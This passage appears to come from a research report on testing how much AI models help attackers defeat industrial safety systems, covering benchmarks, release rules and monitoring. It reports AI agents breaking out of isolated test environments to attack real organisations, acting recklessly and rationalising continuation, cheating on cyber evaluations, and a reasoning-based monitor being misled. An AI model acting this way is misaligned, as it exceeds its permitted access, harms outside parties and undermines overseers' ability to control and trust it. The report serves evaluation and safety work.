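Safeguards change the result enough that a trial needs to test a model with and without them. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The measured uplift therefore reflects both the models' capabilities and their refusals.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but approved security professionals can get access with less blocking. The uplift from the company's models can therefore differ between customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that testers sometimes evaluate models with no cyber safeguards.

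A trial with three groups could separate the effect of the model from the effect of its safeguards. Suppose 5% of people succeed without a model, 8% with the public version and 25% with the safeguards off. The public version gives an uplift of 3 points. The version without safeguards gives 20, so the safeguards prevent 17 points of uplift. The 3-point figure is right for an ordinary customer today, but the 20-point figure is a better guide to what would happen if someone found a reliable way round the safeguards, or if a model of similar ability became available to download.

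Defenders could also reduce uplift by detecting and countering the attack. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests that include defenders, but admit that these would be more complex and expensive and would depend on the defenders' skill. In a trial, the same defenders would have to face attackers with and without a model, preferably without knowing which attackers had one. Defenders could also use AI themselves, which tests of attack alone leave out.

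In Yu and colleagues' trial, people with a model acted against targets outside their permitted area 505 times, compared with 8 times for people without one. Four people were responsible for 87% of the 505, but 15 of the 20 with a model did it at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without. These actions give a hint of what defenders might notice, since they would often, though not always, raise an alarm in a monitored network. If defenders had stopped half of the successful people with a model and a quarter of the successful people without one, the uplift would have fallen from 50 points to about 21.

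Plant operators would be among the people watching a safety system, and the safety controller might respond to an attacker's mistake with a trip, which shuts down the process. A trial that allowed unlimited retries after a trip would overstate participants' chance of success at a plant where engineers investigate the first shutdown.

### What the developers promise to measure

AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous enough to require extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' thresholds for cyberattacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The table summarises four companies' thresholds as of January 2026.

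| Company | Ability that would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | Giving enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws |
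| OpenAI, "Critical" | Developing working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Microsoft, "High" | Helping people of low to medium skill to carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |

None of these descriptions mentions safety systems, and only Microsoft's mentions critical infrastructure, though OpenAI's "critical systems" comes close. An industrial disaster could still meet any of them. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that the frameworks rarely define how much uplift counts as "significant" and generally focus on low-skilled attackers. If the public attribution of Triton is right, its makers had the support of a state research institute. A framework designed around novices might not detect the risk from a model that saved such a team several months.

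Anthropic's entry is already out of date. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July, sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might commit sabotage, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme to help defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks, but it does not commit the company to measuring how much its models would help an attacker. Anthropic has issued five versions of the policy since February, so the January wording for other companies may also have changed.

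The companies' own reports show little sign of industrial testing. The Forum lists nine benchmarks that its members have cited in their model documentation, and says the list is incomplete. The only one built around industrial control systems is SECURE, the set of exam-style questions from 2024, and the Forum records only Amazon as citing it. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as citing tests of general hacking and software skills. When companies do report an uplift study, they can leave out important details. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that model documentation often omits whether participants had a day or a week.

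Outside testers have not published a success rate against an independent SIS, either for a model working alone or for a person using a model. CritBench, PLCBench and the demonstrations by Forescout, Booz Allen and PNNL report no attempt by a model to defeat such a system, and AISI has not said whether Cooling Tower contains one. Private results may exist, since researchers did not expect, for commercial or security reasons, to publish 3 of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Without a measured success rate, a company can report that its model is below a cyber threshold and still not know how much the model would help someone trying to disable a plant's safety system.

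## How to run and publish such tests without creating hazards

Measuring how often an agent defeats an independent safety system would be useful, but each success would also show how to disable a protection against explosions or poisonous releases. Testers therefore have to limit hazardous artifacts, meaning anything a test produces that would help a real attack if it leaked. They also have to keep the agent inside the laboratory, which several experienced organisations failed to do in 2026.

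### What a test leaves behind

| Artifact | What an attacker would gain from it | Ways to limit the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Working attack code | Programming and testing that someone else has done | Avoid tasks that need new code for products in use; otherwise keep the code on the isolated network and delete it after scoring |
| Reference solution | A dependable route to the goal | Write it only for the laboratory's set-up; store it where agents and most staff can't reach it |
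| Full record of a successful run | The route, plus the reasoning behind it | Publish scores and summaries; encrypt the original and set a date for deleting it |
| Map of real equipment | Knowledge of which devices and settings matter at a site | Invent a layout instead of copying an operating plant |
| Agent tuned for the task | The ability to repeat an attack on new targets | Use a general-purpose scaffold; keep any specialised version in the laboratory and delete it afterwards |

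A good test needs a reference solution to prove that the task is possible, even though the surest precaution is never to create one. Zhou and colleagues have to rerun PLCBench's reference solution whenever they make a relevant change to the controller's program, the simulation or the scoring, so they can't delete it after its first use.

A laboratory that deletes all its records after scoring a test has less to leak, but it may never learn that something went wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into real systems during a test the previous January, and it could do so only because it had kept the records (Anthropic, 2026).

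Some copies are also outside the laboratory's control. When an agent uses a commercial model, its instructions and replies pass through the hosting company's computers. GPT 5.5 produced just over half of PLCBench's successful runs, so outside computers handled much of that material regardless of what the researchers published. Running a downloadable model on the laboratory's own machines avoids this, but the strongest models can't be downloaded.

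### PLCBench's release rules

Zhou and colleagues first reduced the hazards in how they designed the experiment. They owned the controllers, simulated the processes, wrote the control programs for the benchmark, and used a network with no route to the internet or any working plant. The agents used functions that the controllers' manufacturers document, and the researchers do not claim to have found a new flaw in any product.

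The researchers' release plan separates the evidence for their results from anything a reader could replay against a real target. They had not yet carried out the plan when they published the paper.

| To be released | Withheld |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's software, process simulations and scoring program | Ready-to-run attack scripts |
| Agents' instructions and tool definitions, with sensitive details removed | Exact commands and values from successful runs |
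| Results of each run, as well as totals | Complete records of successful runs against particular controllers |
| Edited timelines of representative runs | Passwords and addresses of live equipment |
| A software controller on which others can repeat the procedure | |

These rules will let outsiders check the number of successes, but checking that each one was scored correctly will be harder, because the scoring program uses logs and network traffic, and the researchers are withholding the commands in those records.

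The software controller is only a partial substitute for the real ones, because agents had no trouble communicating with it. Anyone who wants to measure how much unfamiliar equipment hinders agents will therefore have to buy similar equipment.

The rules protect mainly against attackers who lack a strong model. On the two controllers that were hardest for the agents, the weaker models almost always failed, but the researchers' reference script always worked. Publishing it would have given people with a weak model, or none, a reliable way to attack that equipment. GPT 5.5 usually succeeded within the one-hour limit for each run, so the script would save little time for someone with that model and similar equipment. The protection will weaken as models of that ability become easier to get.

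Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even the material they plan to release could make an experimental attack easier to assemble. People will also be able to produce new records of successful runs on the software controller. These records should be less useful to an attacker than records from commercial equipment, which is a reasonable argument for releasing only the software version.

### More open and more closed choices

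Keppler and colleagues made CritBench much more open. They published the code and evaluation scripts, and used imitation devices for safety and reproducibility, so anyone can rerun the tests without buying a relay. Rerunning them could also help investigate the unexplained discrepancy in the paper's average scores.

The main hazard in CritBench is its specialised tools, and the paper does not discuss whether to withhold them. Releasing them may have given attackers little, since they build on free software and newer models can increasingly write their own. But the researchers had measured how much such tools help, so they had good reason to discuss the risk of sharing them.

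AISI is more secretive about its cyber ranges. It used to adapt public hacking puzzles but moved to custom-built ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps quotes AISI as saying that the company designed and built ranges for AISI's research.

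AISI shares general-purpose software for running tests and analysing transcripts, but it describes the ranges too briefly for outsiders to rebuild them. Keeping the ranges private limits misuse and keeps the answers out of models' training data. AISI could still state whether Cooling Tower contains an independent safety system, and what counts as completing it, without giving an attacker anything useful.

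### When agents left the test

Release rules do not help if the agent reaches outside systems during a test. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during exercises built by Irregular.

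A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the exercises connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that they had no access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Neither company had monitoring that caught the problem at the time, and the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed either. OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, so a mistake at one contractor affected more than one developer.

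AISI's case was different because it had allowed internet access on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and mistakes in some instructions made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July, when a general security alarm alerted staff, who stopped all the runs within an hour.

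Checking the internet connection before each run would have prevented the incidents at Irregular but not the one at AISI, which knew the connection was open but underestimated what the agents would do with it. AISI now requires a reason for allowing internet access. It is also adding tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

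In August, Anthropic asked organisations testing its less restricted pre-release models to adopt similar practices. It asked them to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to first have the model look for weaknesses in it under close human supervision. It also asked them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because falsely telling a model that there is no internet can lead it to treat real systems as part of the exercise. PLCBench already followed several of these practices.

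Monitoring is difficult because the agents are supposed to behave like attackers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. If one run in 10,000 went out of bounds and a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the others, staff would get about 100 false alarms for each real one. Easier monitoring is another reason to seal the test, since any attempt to connect to the outside is then a reason to stop.

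A monitor also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. When Anthropic later tested its new monitors on records of the incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' values. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions in about 80% of attempts. Newer models did better, but two of them still took such actions in about 30% of attempts. Progress also varies between companies. AISI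 reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's good behaviour to contain it.

### Why physical equipment raises the stakes

Testers can restore a virtual machine from a copy in moments, but they can't quickly undo damage to a controller, like the one ruined in Forescout's experiment, or an injury to a technician. A real process may also involve heat, pressure or moving parts, so a mistake can be dangerous even if the network is completely isolated.

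In a test of a safety system, the agent tries to disable the protection that normally keeps the equipment safe. The laboratory would therefore need a second protection that the agent cannot reach, such as a mechanical relief valve or a hard-wired stop button. Connecting a real safety controller to a simulated process would remove most of the physical danger. This setup would not show whether equipment would break, but that matters little if the aim is to find out whether the protection can fail silently.

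An escape would also have worse consequences. At Irregular, a fictional company shared its name with a real website, and models attacked that website. A similar mistake by an agent with an industrial target could shut down a working plant or remove one of its protections.

Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs internet access, because real attackers use it. For work on a safety controller, testers could provide most of what an attacker would look up by copying manuals and software into the laboratory beforehand. The result could understate the risk, since an attacker might still find something the testers left out. But a possible underestimate is better than giving internet access to an agent instructed to defeat safety systems.

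### Open and closed benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues argue that an open benchmark helps defenders track what agents can do, decide where to intervene and compare protections under the same conditions. Openness also lets outsiders find errors, as Zhu and colleagues did when they found serious faults in seven of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined. An organisation that keeps its tests private can look for errors itself, and AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But outsiders depend on the organisation to look and to publish what it finds.

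Anthropic's investigation is good evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January incident. Staff found the missing records while gathering material for a planned independent review by METR. Secrecy can also make people suspicious. According to the legal news service Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the power of new models. Anthropic has since published the record of its most serious case, so outsiders can judge it for themselves.

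The argument for secrecy is stronger for safety systems than for most software because plants keep the same equipment for many years, and a published method for disabling a common safety controller could put many sites at risk at once. Nobody can recall such a method once it is public, whereas a mistaken success rate can mislead people only until someone corrects it.

But withholding code may protect less than it used to. In October, AISI published tests of whether AI coding agents could recreate biological software from limited published information, and considered the implications for access restrictions. If a paper describes a method closely enough for a model to reconstruct it, as PNNL's tool reconstructed an attack, keeping the code private achieves little. Release rules therefore need to cover the paper as well as the code.

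Much of what readers need to judge a test is of little use to an attacker, including the number of attempts, the definition of success, the stage at which each attempt failed, and whether the safety system was independent. Researchers should publish these details even when they keep everything else private. Material such as full run records is harder to decide on, because the same details that let readers check a score would let an attacker copy the attack.

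### Auditors, vetted researchers and early notice

An independent auditor can examine such records without making them public, and can still disagree openly and tell readers whether the missing parts matter. METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of other risks in this way. In one review, METR (2026) saw non-public material and said publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. In another, METR (2026) read an unredacted report and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

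METR's agreement to investigate the 2026 incidents gives it access to records from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. An auditor still depends heavily on what the company hands over, but less so if it chooses which records to check. If an auditor rescored 30 randomly chosen runs and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 10%. For a benchmark the size of PLCBench, an auditor could check every success.

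Vetted researchers could go further and repeat the test. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has set up a taskforce of developers, evaluators and security specialists to work out how outsiders can get secure access to advanced models (RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes two obstacles: outside evaluators usually see only a model's inputs and outputs, and remote evaluations can expose the model to theft. Anthropic reports that giving government testers deeper access helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses in its safeguards.

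These arrangements cover access to models, but a similar approach could work for a hazardous benchmark. Each additional copy makes a leak more likely. If 50 vetted groups each had a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Keeping the benchmark in one laboratory would be safer. Researchers could submit agents to it and receive only the scores and an edited account of each run. Someone would still have to decide who qualifies, and researchers without the right connections might be denied access. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share evidence such as model transcripts, which would at least make the rules clear before a dispute.

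Telling equipment makers early is useful when a test reveals a flaw they can fix. AISI notified GitHub, the software-sharing service its agents had used, before publishing, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left there. Zhou and colleagues don't rely on early notice or delayed publication as a safeguard. That is reasonable, because they claim no new flaw, and a manufacturer can't easily fix an agent's ability to learn how ordinary functions work.

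A successful attack on a safety controller might well reveal a new flaw, which the researchers would need to report to the manufacturer first. Plants often wait for a planned shutdown to update such equipment, so many could remain exposed long after a fix was available. The researchers might therefore have to withhold the details of the flaw for years, but they could publish the success rate much sooner.
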